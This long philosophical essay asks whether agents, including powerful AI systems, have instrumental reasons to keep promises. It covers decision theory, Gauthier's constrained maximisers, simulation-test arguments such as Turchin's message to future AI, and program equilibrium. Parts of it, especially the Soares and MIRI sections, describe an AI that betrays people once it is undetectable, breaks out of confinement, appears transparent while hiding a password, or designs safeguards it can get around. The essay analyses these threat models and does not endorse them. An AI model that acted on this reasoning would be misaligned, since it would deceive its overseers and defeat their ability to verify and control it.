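Suppose a dying woman gives her brother 10,000 in cash to pass on to her daughter, who knows nothing about it. He promises to do so, and she dies that night. If he keeps the money and a note among her papers mentions it, he risks being found out. If she left no note, no later agent will hold breaking his promise against him, and the only relevant model of him is the one his sister formed before she handed over the cash. Critch's question of whether she would have trusted him if she had imagined this moment still applies, as does the dispute about whether a past forecast can give him a reason now. Her death doesn't affect that dispute, because he already couldn't causally influence her forecast when he decided what to do.

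Suppose a man dying alone in a mountain hut has a sealed letter that a friend asked him to deliver unread. He is curious, and if he reads it and burns it, whoever finds him will assume it was lost. Years later, a biographer may work out from his diaries what he would have done with a sealed letter. Under causal decision theory, this gives him no reason to leave it sealed, because nothing he does tonight will change the diaries. Functional decision theory can give him one if he cares what she concludes and she reaches her conclusion by following his reasoning. If she only counts his past lapses, her conclusion would be the same whatever his reasoning led him to do in the hut. Even at its strongest, this reason is weak, and most of its strength would have to come from the friend's prediction of what he would do, not the biographer's.

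The third agent is a program that wants trees planted and will be erased by its operators at midnight. It holds a budget on trust and could divert the money to have 40,000 trees planted before then. The operators will read its logs afterwards and decide whether to run a successor with the same goal, which would plant 300,000 trees. A clean log raises the chance of a successor from 30% to 50%, so honouring the trust adds 60,000 trees on average, more than diverting the money would. The program therefore leaves the budget alone for purely causal reasons. If it counted only trees planted before midnight, it would take the money.

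The program would also take the money if diverting it could plant 80,000 trees. The log gives it a reason to behave well only when it has less to gain from diverting the money, which falls short of a trustworthy disposition. If the operators could tell from the log what the program would have done with 80,000 trees at stake, they could make the successor depend on its whole policy. The program would then have to consider what that policy was worth, and the disagreement between causal and functional decision theory would return.

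### Ford's cosmic audit

Each of these cases depends on who will read the evidence and whether they care. The writer Adam Ford considers the widest possible range of readers in his argument from what he calls cosmic auditability. The argument has five steps.

1. Agents far more capable than this one will eventually examine it, or what it has left behind.
2. Its conduct leaves traces that survive until then.
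3. They can read minds and traces almost perfectly, so it cannot disguise a betrayal.
4. They penalise defectors.
5. Its goals extend to whatever they would do to it or to its projects.

Even an agent that nobody nearby can punish would then have an instrumental reason to be trustworthy. This reason is entirely causal as long as the betrayal itself leaves traces.

For the first step, Ford can draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that humanity probably shares the cosmos with a "cosmic host", the agents whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligent machines, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Such agents could influence places they cannot reach, because if an agent elsewhere cares about what happens in their region, they can treat its interests there according to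 their model of how it behaves at home. One member of the host might even care how a minor agent behaves only because another member is modelling that agent. Bostrom concludes that we have a prudential reason to respect the host's norms insofar as whether we do so affects what happens to us or our interests.

That conclusion depends on several conditions, which *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) examines. Advanced civilisations would have to be rational, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the cosmos at large. Those preferences would have to give us moral or prudential reasons to act, and a superintelligence would have to be able to discover them. Many conceivable civilisations would not satisfy the fourth step of Ford's argument. Some might not care what happens elsewhere. Others might hide for fear of attack, or lie dormant for billions of years until a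 colder universe makes computing more efficient.

Distance is another problem for Ford. He compares his auditors to a universal leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace, but Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* observes that time and space make a central enforcer far harder to maintain across the cosmos than in a country. Scattered auditors might do some of the enforcement without a centre, but an agent would then have to ask whether they would all penalise the same things.

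### An agent that may be under test

An agent that seems to be the strongest in its world may regard Ford's auditors as too remote to matter. In other arguments, the auditor is much closer because the agent's whole world may be a test.

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations hardly ever simulate their own history, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. A passage in *Nick Bostrom on Technology* argues that if nobody can be sure of being at the basement level, the real world beneath all the simulations, then everybody has to consider that simulators may reward or punish them. Even the civilisation in the basement may therefore have a reason to behave ethically.

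Turchin (2021) addresses *Message to Any Future AI* to a machine that has escaped human control and has a goal unrelated to human welfare, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Turchin expects the machine to read what people have written about AI, and he tries to persuade it that sparing humanity will get it more paperclips.

Turchin starts from a promise Rolf Nelson made in 2007. If people ever built a friendly AI, Nelson would have it simulate hostile AIs and switch off any that destroyed their simulated humanity. A real hostile AI could not tell whether it was one of the simulated ones. Turchin points out that it might not believe a friendly AI would ever exist, so he adds others who might have reasons to test it. Developers test systems for safety before release, an AI may test a new version of itself, and a distant superintelligence may want to know what other kinds of AI it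 is likely to meet.

Turchin estimates a 0.5 chance that the machine is in a simulation, a 0.1 chance that such a simulation tests its behaviour, and a 0.1 chance that such a test is mainly about whether it is violent to its creators. The product is 0.005. Looking after humanity would take less than one millionth of the machine's resources, so he claims a return of at least 5,000 times what it uses. He presents the three figures as minimum estimates, but he has little to support the two estimates of 0.1, and the calculation assumes that the machine loses everything whenever it fails a test.

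Donald Hobson objected that a machine which values only real paperclips should act as if it were real, because nothing it does in a simulation affects them. Critch faces the same difficulty when the modelled chooser does not share the real chooser's goals. Turchin's best answer is that developers may use the simulation to decide what to release. A machine that fails will never have a real copy making paperclips, so even one that cares only about the real world has a reason to pass. Once released, the copy has a reason to keep behaving well only as long as it cannot tell that the test is over. Turchin therefore suggests that testers may deceive a machine about its age and power, so that even one that seems to rule a galaxy could not be sure that the test was over.

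Turchin also compares the machine to Parfit's hitchhiker. Humans can benefit from its benevolence only after they have built it, and they would not have built it if they had expected it not to be benevolent. He answers the objection that somebody else would have built an AI anyway by saying that it would have been a different AI with a different goal. But the driver in Parfit's example can tell from the hitchhiker's face whether he will pay. Developers who cannot foresee what a machine will do cannot base their decision to build it on what it will do, so the second step of the argument for trustworthiness fails. Without the hitchhiker comparison, Turchin's argument supports kindness to the weak, whether or not they have trusted anyone.

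*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) considers a machine that is harder to deter because it has worked out that creatures like humans practically always lose to machines like itself. It might conclude that hardly any humans survive to run tests. The post proposes simulations whose operators edit the inhabitants' minds so that false conclusions about mathematics and logic seem proven to them. In one example, a cabal of old ladies who are wizards believe that they rule their world and that magic is a logical necessity. After some years, the operators bring them out and give large resources in the outer world to those who were merciful to the weak. The others are neither rewarded nor punished, because the operators may be under test themselves. A machine that knew such tests were possible could not fully trust even its proof that it had won.

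One commenter doubted that announcing such tests to influence a machine gives it much evidence that anyone runs them, since a civilisation that had never had trouble controlling its AI would have no motive to run them. The post's author conceded that the evidence would be slight, but suggested that any civilisation in which one side feared total defeat would have a similar motive. The author also described the tests as a kind of insurance. If neither humans nor machines can be certain which of them tends to win, each could gain by giving up a little where it wins in return for a little where it loses.

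### How much an audit has to threaten

All these arguments depend on the same comparison. An agent that cares only about the expected result should hold back from a betrayal if

chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects the betrayal × loss if it does > gain from the betrayal.

Suppose the borrower gains an extra 150 by keeping everything. If he puts the chance of an audit at 10% and the chance that an audit detects him at 50%, he should repay only if detection would cost him more than 3,000. If the chance of an audit is 1%, that threshold rises to 30,000. If everything he stands to lose is worth only 300 to him, he should repay only if the chance of being both audited and detected is above 50%.

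Turchin's machine, by contrast, gives up one millionth of what it has to avoid losing all of it, so a combined chance of one in a million is enough to justify the sacrifice. The Karma Tests post proposes giving up even less, a billionth of the universe, which at its figure of 10²² stars within reach would still leave ten trillion stars for weaker agents. A remote audit can therefore be a good reason for kindness that requires almost no sacrifice, but it is a much weaker reason for trustworthiness, which matters most when the agent would gain a lot from betrayal.

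A defender can compensate for a low probability by raising the stakes, and the post mentions a reward of a googolplex times more paperclips. But an agent that responds to stakes of that size, however improbable, will obey anyone who names a large enough number. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is worth a life of piety. Turchin says that much of his message works this way, but replies that some of his probabilities, such as the chance of being in a simulation, are not small.

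The comparison also shows that Ford only needs auditors who condemn defaulters more often than people who repaid, even if they can't read minds almost perfectly. If they condemn 60% of defaulters and 50% of people who repaid, defaulting raises an audited borrower's risk of being condemned by only 10 percentage points. With a 10% chance of an audit, the penalty would then have to exceed 15,000.

The reliance on surviving traces is a more serious weakness, because the agent may be able to remove them. Suppose an audit has a 10% chance of happening and a 50% chance of detecting a default, and the penalty is 6,000. The expected loss is 300, so the borrower repays. If he can spend 50 on destroying the evidence, and this cuts the chance of detection to 5%, the expected loss falls to 30. He is then 70 better off by defaulting. The agents most able to destroy evidence are the powerful ones whom nobody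 nearby can punish, and they are the agents Ford most wants to restrain.

### Judges of opposite taste

The argument so far has assumed that every possible judge dislikes betrayal. But a simulator could be looking for ruthless agents and switch off the ones that keep their word. This possibility counts against restraint, so the agent has to subtract the expected loss from the left-hand side of the comparison.

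With the same 50% chance of detection and penalty of 6,000, a 10% chance of an ordinary judge makes repaying worth 300 more to the borrower. A 5% chance of an opposite judge, equally perceptive and harsh, reduces this to 150, which equals his gain from defaulting and leaves him indifferent. At 10%, the two judges cancel, and he again gains 150 by defaulting. A rarer opposite judge with a larger penalty could also cancel the 300, such as a 1% chance of one whose penalty was 60,000.

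When a machine gives up almost nothing by showing restraint, even a slightly higher chance of facing a judge who rewards restraint makes it worthwhile. If Turchin's machine put its chance of facing an ordinary test at 0.005 and of facing an opposite one at 0.0049, the difference would still be a hundred times what it would lose by sparing humanity. But if the two figures were reversed, it would have an equally strong reason to do harm. The case for restraint therefore depends on which kind of judge is more likely, even when the machine has almost nothing to lose by it.

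Turchin replies that the two mistakes are not equally serious. A machine that spares humanity can reverse its decision later, while one that destroys humanity cannot, so it should wait until it knows more. This is a good reply in the case he is discussing, but it only supports delay and would no longer apply if the machine learned enough. It also gives the borrower little reason to repay now, since he could keep the money and repay it later if he came to fear a judge.

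Another reply appeals to the judges' own interests. Like the lender, agents of almost any kind gain from partners who keep their word, so more of them should prefer trustworthiness than its opposite. But advanced agents may not converge on shared norms, and even if they did, a judge who wants others to keep their word to it might not care how they treated anyone else. It might take their treatment of the weak as evidence of how they would treat it, but the stronger the judge is, the less it needs to trust anyone. The reply works best for judges like Bostrom's host, which may care about places it does not control and would have to rely on whoever is there.

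David Matolcsi raised a related objection in the comments on the Karma Tests post, asking how a machine could know that its simulators want it to be kind to humans. They might be crystal people who care only that nobody breaks rocks. Each such possibility adds another requirement the machine must meet to be safe, without cancelling the reason to be kind to humans. The author answered that the machine should be kind to every weaker agent, since the universe has room for them all, and that evolution would rarely produce creatures who wanted human misery more than humans want to avoid it. Matolcsi replied that there is no longer room for everyone once "agent" and "existing" can mean anything, and that beings in a world with a different logic need not have evolved.

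Even a judge with the right tastes might accept very little. *An appeal to AI superintelligence* gives an imagined machine reasons not to preserve humanity. It grants that some opposing arguments are valid, but only as reasons to keep a few humans. A commenter on the earlier appeal that it answers worried that a machine acting on such reasons might keep people alive without giving them lives worth living.

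Matolcsi proposes starting with much less alien partners. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history has been branching since the race to build AI began, and humans keep control in some branches while machines take it in others. The winners in these nearby branches would first make deals with one another, because each can form a reasonable idea of what the others want, and only then look for partners further away.

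## How well each side has to predict the other

Step 2 of the argument for trustworthiness requires the forecast to depend on what the agent would really do, whether the forecaster is a lender, a driver in the desert or a distant civilisation. For Newcomb's problem, a short calculation shows that the predictor does not have to be almost perfect, which answers the objection that nobody can predict that well.

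### Accuracy and sensitivity

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the chooser makes. If she takes box A alone, she finds the million whenever he is right. If she takes both boxes, she finds it only when he is wrong, but she also collects the 1,000 in box B. Her average winnings are:

- A alone: *p* × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking A alone is better when 2*p* × 1,000,000 is more than 1,001,000, which means the predictor has to be right more than 50.05% of the time. He would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. The threshold rises with the amount in box B. It is 54% if B holds 80,000 and 75% if B holds 500,000. If B holds a million, she has no reason to leave it even if the predictor is infallible. A causal decision theorist can accept these calculations as a comparison of how one-boxers and two-boxers fare, and still take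 both boxes.

The calculation assumes that the predictor is equally good at predicting both choices. If 99 people in 100 take A alone, a predictor who fills A for everybody, without studying anyone, is right 99% of the time. But a chooser who knows his method should take both boxes, because A will be full whatever she chooses.

*Accuracy* is how often forecasts come true. *Sensitivity* is how much the forecast about this particular agent would have changed if the agent had been going to act differently. In Newcomb's problem, sensitivity is the chance that box A is full if the chooser would take it alone, minus the chance that it is full if she would take both boxes. With the usual payoffs, this difference has to be more than 0.001 for one-boxing to be worthwhile. The predictor who fills every box has a sensitivity of zero, so his 99% accuracy gives her no reason to one-box. A predictor who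 is right 51% of the time about either choice has a sensitivity of 0.02, which gives her a good reason to one-box.

### Two lenders who are right equally often

Let *a* be the chance that the borrower gets the loan if he is going to repay it, and *b* the chance that he gets it if he is going to keep everything. On average he makes 150*a* if he is honest and 300*b* if he is dishonest, so he makes more by being honest when *a* is more than twice *b*.

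| | Strict lender | Lenient lender |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an honest borrower gets the loan (*a*) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance that a dishonest borrower gets the loan (*b*) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average for an honest borrower | 90 | 135 |
| Average for a dishonest borrower | 60 | 150 |

If half the applicants are honest, both lenders judge 70% of them correctly. The difference between *a* and *b* is 0.4 for both lenders. Yet applicants do better by being honest with the strict lender and dishonest with the lenient one.

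The loan differs from Newcomb's problem in this respect because the borrower can cheat only if he gets the loan, whereas the chooser can collect the 1,000 in box B even if A is empty. For the chooser, all that matters is how much taking only A raises the chance that A is full. The borrower gains twice as much from a loan if he cheats, so he does better by being honest only if honesty more than doubles his chance of getting one. A lender who never lent to cheats would give him a reason to be honest even if she also turned away most honest people. A lender who is equally accurate about both kinds of borrower has to be right more than two thirds of the time, or more than about 91% of the time if cheating brings in ten times as much as repaying.

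If a lender decides by postcode, her past decisions don't reveal *a* and *b* for a given borrower. Suppose she lends to everyone north of the river and nobody south of it, and 60% of honest applicants but only 20% of dishonest ones live in the north. Her records will look exactly like the strict lender's, but being honest doesn't improve any applicant's own chance of a loan.

Lenders also choose how strict to be. Compared with the strict lender, the lenient one accepts an extra 30% of honest applicants, earning 50 on each, and an extra 30% of dishonest applicants, losing 100 on each. Leniency is therefore more profitable once over two thirds of applicants are honest, but it also makes cheating worthwhile for borrowers. If both sides can adapt, honesty should spread under strict lenders until about two thirds of applicants are honest, then decline as lenders become more lenient. Borrowers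 may therefore have the least reason to be honest where most of them already are.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has to judge the other. Gauthier (1992) argues in *Morals by agreement*, first published in 1986, that morality is a constraint which rational agents have reason to accept even if they care nothing for one another. He compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always makes the choice that is best for her, taking the other player's choice as given. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate, and defects against everyone else.

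Constrained maximisers would do better than straightforward maximisers if everyone's disposition were completely visible, since they would cooperate with each other and nobody could exploit them. They would do worse if dispositions were invisible. Gauthier's agents are "translucent", meaning others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing.

He calculates how accurate these judgements have to be. The payoffs are those in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma table divided by three: 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one and is exploited.

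Everyone can expect 1/3 from mutual defection. A constrained maximiser meets another with chance *r*, and with chance *p* they recognise each other and she gains 1/3. With chance 1 − *r* she meets a straightforward maximiser, and with chance *q* he exploits her and she loses 1/3. On average she gets

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains only by meeting a constrained one and exploiting her, which adds 2/3. On average he gets

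1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

Constrained maximisers therefore do better when *rp* is greater than (1 − *r*)*q* + 2*rq*. Dividing by *rq* gives

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

Mutual recognition has to be more than 3 times as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and more than 11 times as likely if only a tenth is. If the probability of mutual recognition, *p*, is 0.8 and the probability of exploitation, *q*, is 0.2, the ratio is 4. In the evenly divided population, constrained maximisers then average 0.43 and straightforward ones 0.40. When a tenth of the population is constrained, the figures are 0.30 and 0.35, and constrained maximisers do worse than if they had defected against everyone.

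Gauthier's calculation leaves out the case in which only one of two constrained maximisers recognises the other, so one cooperates and the other defects. Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* refines the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation and considering what values the measures of translucency can take.

We can include these accidents in a simple version where everyone judges each other player correctly with probability *s*, independently of anyone else's judgement. With the original payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. A constrained maximiser averages 1 + *s* with other constrained maximisers and *s* with straightforward maximisers, or *r* + *s* overall. A straightforward maximiser averages 1 + 2*r*(1 − *s*). Constrained maximisers do better when *s* is greater than (1 + *r*)/(1 + 2*r*).

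| Share of constrained maximisers | Gauthier's ratio *p*/*q* must exceed | With accidents included, accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 25% | 5 | 83% |
| 10% | 11 | 92% |
| 1% | 101 | 99% |

People who know each other well might reach 75%. The first few constrained maximisers in a population of defectors seem much less likely to reach 99%. Their best option is to seek each other out, because *r* is really the chance of meeting another constrained maximiser, which a small group can make high by dealing mostly with its own members. The numbers also depend on people staying equally good at recognising each other as constraint spreads. If they become careless, as the lenders did, they lose some of the advantage of a large share.

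Franssen's main criticism is that Gauthier's argument fits only a single actor entering a population of people who follow fixed rules. If two rational actors meet, each must choose a disposition while the other is also choosing, and both will choose constraint only under certain conditions. If *p*/*q* is 4 and *r* is one player's estimate of the chance that the other will choose constraint, she should choose it only when *r* is above one third. If both expect constraint, both choose it, and if neither expects it, neither does.

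The economist Robert Sugden discusses a similar problem in which two footballers must act at the same time. If one passes left and the other runs left, they have a 10% chance of scoring. If both go right, the chance is 11%, and otherwise it is zero. Right is better for both, but each has a reason to go right only if he expects the other to. Sugden suggests in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that constrained maximisation resembles "team reasoning", in which players ask what *we* should do instead of what each should do given what he expects of the other. Gauthier applied constrained maximisation only to cases like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Sugden would extend it to problems like the footballers'. Two players who used team reasoning to choose their dispositions would choose constraint, though each would still need some confidence that the other was using team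 reasoning too.

Sugden also defends Gauthier against game theorists who think a rational player can't coherently cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He treats payoffs as recording what a player would prefer if no other rational agent were involved. Her choice in a game doesn't follow from such payoffs by definition, so whether cooperating can be rational remains open.

Another criticism, made in *Morals by Convention*, is that once two constrained maximisers have found each other, it is rational for each to become a straightforward maximiser, and that Gauthier can avoid this only by giving up a purely instrumental account of rationality for an "expressive" one. This repeats the causal decision theorist's objection to step 5. Better judgement of character would make such a change of mind less profitable but would not settle whether it was rational.

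### Looking trustworthy

If other people have to rely on outward signs, a borrower may do better by faking trustworthiness than by being trustworthy. A borrower who could completely fool the strict lender would get the loan as often as an honest one but keep 300 instead of 150. He would average 180 against the honest borrower's 90, so a perfect disguise would be worth up to 90 to him. If the disguise cost nothing, the lender would have to turn him away more than half the times she would have accepted an honest borrower to remove his advantage.

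Some signs are hard to imitate. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, uses the example of a blush that reveals a lie. Blushing is embarrassing at the time, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. In his model, people's tastes develop according to how well they solve problems that require a commitment people will later want to break. The loan is one such problem, and a borrower benefits from blushing only if she can't control it.

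Frank's model is a good explanation of how a conscience could benefit the person who has it. It gives less support to the instrumental argument, because a borrower with a conscience has different goals from one without. If a borrower without a conscience can't acquire one before meeting the lender, and can lie without blushing, the model gives him no reason to repay.

People stop relying on a sign once too many cheats display it, which limits the number of imitators but doesn't eliminate them. The lender makes a profit as long as more than two thirds of the people who show a sign are honest, so she can keep relying on it while there are fewer than half as many imitators as honest borrowers.

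A third reply is that long acquaintance makes trustworthiness harder to fake. An imitator who has to keep up the act for years, in situations he did not choose, has to work harder at it and has more chances to slip. But long acquaintance is useful partly because of the record it leaves, since a single betrayal can end a friendship. That threat has no force in a last dealing that nobody else will hear about, and his friend can then rely only on what she has already learned about him.

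These replies work when borrowers can't fully hide their intentions and lenders are roughly as clever as they are. An agent that could fake any sign of trustworthiness, among people who couldn't detect the deception, would have no instrumental reason to be trustworthy.

### Soares on people who can only guess

Nate Soares, one of the two proposers of functional decision theory, has argued that powerful AI systems could be in this position with respect to humans. Some people hope that an AI using the theory would cooperate with humanity, or at least leave it a few stars. He thinks they mistake a method of getting what one wants for a friendly temperament. A functional decision theorist takes both boxes if a coin toss decided whether box A was filled, and she defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

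Soares's main example is an AI that wants only paperclips. The people who have it locked in a computer are willing to release it if it will give them half of the universe it can reach. Soares thinks that in reality such an AI would trick them or break out, or that some institution would release it anyway because a competitor was close behind. The example assumes that none of this happens and that these people really can decide whether to release it.

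The people holding the AI study it but don't fully understand it. They put the chance that it will keep its promise to give them half the universe at 50%, so they expect a quarter on average. That is more than they expect from the next AI somebody builds, so they let it out. Years later, when it can work out exactly how they made this decision, the AI asks whether they would have kept it locked up if it had planned to betray them. They would not, because it would have looked the same to them and they would have made the same estimate. Since they would have released it either way, it keeps everything.

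This case works like the loan, but with larger numbers. The AI gets half the universe if it keeps its word and all of it if it betrays people, so honesty is the better choice only if an honest AI is more than twice as likely to be released as a treacherous one. If people are only guessing which kind they have, both are equally likely to be released, and betrayal gets the AI twice as many paperclips on average.

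The paperclip maker cares only about whether these people, looking at its program, would have decided differently if it had been going to act differently. Soares agrees that human examiners shown a range of possible programs would probably do better than chance, releasing more well-meaning AIs than hostile ones. But their accuracy across many AIs doesn't establish that their decision about this one depends on how it will act.

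The AI has an incentive to make itself easy to understand, because people would have a reason to release it if they could verify that it would keep its word. Soares argues that it has a stronger incentive to appear easy to understand while hiding something. He imagines an AI with a password buried in a part of its mind that humans can't interpret. Another superintelligence could find the password, proving that it understood the AI well enough to make its own cooperation conditional on the AI's. The AI would keep its word to anyone who found the password and cheat everyone else.

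Even people who could predict the AI's conduct would have to state what they wanted precisely enough to bind it. A request for "half of the universe, used well" leaves almost everything unspecified. If another AI were nearly ready, it could ask the paperclip maker for less than people were asking, and the paperclip maker might bargain with that AI instead. Soares suspects that anyone able to solve these problems would understand minds well enough to build an AI that wanted good things for humanity without a bargain.

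His point about sensitivity is hard to dispute and is a careful statement of step 2. His further claim that people will remain unable to read such a mind is a forecast about science, and much of his pessimism depends on it.

### MIRI on promises to the young

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, take the same position with a different emphasis. They consider a young AI that is indifferent to human preferences and that people could still shut down. The AI offers to share the universe with people if they let it grow into a superintelligence. The researchers say people should refuse, because the AI will have neither a moral nor a practical motive to keep its promise.

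Their first reason is that an AI is unlikely to have a human sense of honour. People often keep promises even when they have nothing more to gain. The usual explanation is that our ancestors dealt with the same people repeatedly and needed good reputations, and that a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than one that appeared only when their reputations were at stake. An AI is produced by a different process, which is unlikely to give it the same general dislike. If it did end up with some preference about promises, the preference would probably be a strange one that happy human lives did not satisfy. Even among people, honour often fails when one side becomes much stronger. European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist and the colonists had, in effect, no future dealings to protect.

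The second reason is that once the AI is a superintelligence, nobody can punish it for breaking its word. MIRI's researchers test this against a case where both sides badly need a deal. A laboratory has one AI, and a reckless rival will finish another in two months. The second AI would kill everyone and destroy the first AI too. The first AI would benefit greatly from making a binding commitment, and MIRI's researchers are willing to suppose it could. But people could not tell whether it had. It might be lying, or it might be sincerely wrong about what it will decide when it is far more intelligent, as a four-year-old might be about which promises they will feel bound by as an adult.

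The AI also couldn't help by supplying tools for inspecting its own mind, because people couldn't tell whether the tools worked. An AI clever enough to design good safeguards could design ones it can get around.

MIRI's researchers compare the AI to a used-car dealer. A working car is worth 10,000 dollars to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is 8,000. If dealers chose cars at random, the buyer should pay whenever more than 80% of them worked. But these dealers can tell who knows about cars. They sell working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else, so an ignorant buyer can't use the proportion of working cars on the lot to predict whether his will work.

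The comparison shows that a trustworthy disposition can be too general to be worth having. Suppose some lenders can predict perfectly whether the borrower will repay, and the rest lend to anyone. Honesty earns him 150 from every lender, while dishonesty earns him 300 from those who lend to anyone and nothing from the others. If he can't tell the two groups apart, he should be honest with everyone when more than half of the lenders can predict him. If he can tell them apart, he does best by cheating those who lend to anyone, so the five-step argument gives him a reason to be trustworthy only towards the lenders who can predict him.

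MIRI's researchers think people should keep their promises to AI systems, whether or not the systems are conscious, and should not make promises they don't intend to keep. They also concede that weaker AIs might keep their deals.

### When a little sensitivity is enough

If people asked for less, they could get by with much weaker predictions. Suppose the AI would have to give up a fraction *f* of what it could otherwise take. Keeping its word leaves it with 1 − *f*, so honesty pays when

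*a*(1 − *f*) > *b*,

where *a* and *b* are now its chances of release if it is honest and if it is treacherous. If *f* is one half, *a* must be more than twice *b*. If *f* is one hundredth, *a* only has to be about 1% larger than *b*. A single star system is roughly 10⁻²⁴ of what the AI could reach, so a difference between the two chances of about one part in 10²⁴ would be enough.

Soares thinks that, from the AI's point of view, human judgement could be even less sensitive than that, though this seems incredible. After its release, the AI can delay its decision while it studies how people think, examines whatever records remain of their inspection, and sees that they were looking in the wrong place. To become confident enough, it needs evidence about as strong as 80 fair coins all landing heads, which he thinks is feasible for a superintelligence that can use a star's worth of resources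 on the question.

His answer depends on the AI finding that people were insensitive to what it would do. If they had understood even one relevant part of its reasoning, further study would confirm that too. But the AI can plan to give people resources only where the evidence shows that its conduct made a difference, so people who could not have detected betrayal will get nothing. The small request improves their chances only if the AI remains unsure after investigating, or if investigating would take more resources than granting the request. Soares concedes that people are more likely to get a star than a galaxy, and an asteroid than a star.

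The reply is stronger for humans, because a borrower usually can't examine how his lender decided. If cheating would bring him 160 instead of 150, he should be honest if being an honest man would make him about 7% more likely to get the loan. Many friends and employers could probably tell honest people from dishonest ones well enough to make that difference, even if they would be poor judges of someone tempted by a fortune.

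### When somebody stronger does the predicting

People who can't predict a powerful agent might still benefit if other agents can. Later auditors were one example, but these other agents don't have to come later or test anyone. They might refuse to deal with an agent that exploits the weak.

Soares describes a case in which this would work. Suppose a functional decision theorist expects 10% of the players she meets to be rocks marked "cooperate". The other 90% cooperate with her only if she would cooperate with both them and a rock. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, cooperating with everyone gets her 2 each time. Defecting against rocks gets her 3 from a tenth of her encounters and 1 from the rest, or 1.2 on average. She should cooperate with the rocks as long as more than half of the players she expects to meet would defect against her if she did not.

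Soares doubts that the real universe is like this. Players count according to how much they have to offer, not how many there are. In his example the weak party has half of everything the AI can reach, so the AI's other potential partners would together have to offer more than that to make honesty worthwhile. He also doesn't see why many of them would object, since a powerful agent that can verify how the AI behaves towards it has little need to know how the AI treats those who can't. With a smaller request, the other partners would not have to offer much, but enough of them would still have to care.

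An outsider could also advise the person deciding whether to trust. The car buyer can take a mechanic along, and a lender who knows nothing about borrowers can consult someone who does. Suppose the lender follows the advice of someone who approves 90% of honest borrowers and 10% of dishonest ones. The borrower then gets 135 on average if he is honest and 30 if he is dishonest, so he has a strong reason to be honest even though the lender could not have judged him herself.

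She does have to judge the adviser, who might take a bribe, since a borrower who can gain 150 by cheating can afford to pay one. Judging the adviser may be easier than judging the borrower, because she can test the adviser on borrowers whose records she already knows and pay the same fee whatever the verdict. With a young superintelligence, the only competent adviser might be another superintelligence. MIRI's researchers think two superintelligences could read each other well enough to make a binding deal, which might not include the people who asked for advice.

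## Löb's theorem and programs that prove each other's cooperation

Much of the doubt about the five-step argument comes from how badly people read one another. Game theorists have studied the opposite extreme, in which each player sees the other's complete decision procedure before acting. Ken Binmore suggested this setting in the 1980s. His players are computing machines, and each begins by showing the other a number that encodes its whole program. The other player still has to work out what the program will do.

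### Programs that cooperate with their own copies

Two people each submit a program. The programs read each other's source code, and then each one cooperates or defects in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are the same as before: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither person would gain by submitting a different one.

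The economist Preston McAfee, in an unpublished article of 1984, and J. V. Howard, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), independently found a program that makes cooperation an equilibrium. The program, which later writers call CliqueBot, compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. If both authors submit it, each gets 2. If only one does, CliqueBot defects and the other author gets at most 1.

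Howard's program can recognise an exact copy of itself without containing its own full text, which would have to include another copy, and so on. It is made up of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions tell the computer to check that the other program consists of the quoted text followed by the same text in quotation marks, so only an identical program passes. Logicians use a similar device to write a sentence of arithmetic that refers to itself, and the proof of Löb's theorem depends on such a sentence.

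Howard imagines a tournament between five copies of this program and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays the other nine once. The defectors get 1 from every game, so they finish with 9. The self-recognising programs get 2 from each of their four copies and 1 from each defector, so they finish with 13.

Howard points out that two programs could differ in everything except the subroutine they use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and compare only that subroutine. This is his reply to the objection that two copies of a program are really one player, so there is no dilemma between them.

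The main weakness is that the comparison is so strict. Howard points out that adding a few spaces to the program would produce a new type, which would cooperate with its own copies and defect against the original. He wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee wrote his as a formula in the theory of computable functions. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues observe in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the two programs would have defected against each other.

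A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, and Nakayama defines a program that recognises similar programs as well as exact copies. But somebody still has to decide in advance which texts or similarities count, and the program won't cooperate with any others, even those that would cooperate with it.

An author who wants to cooperate with such strangers needs a program that responds to what the other program does, however that other program is written. Running the other program leads to the infinite regress described earlier, so the author's program has to look for a proof of what the other will do.

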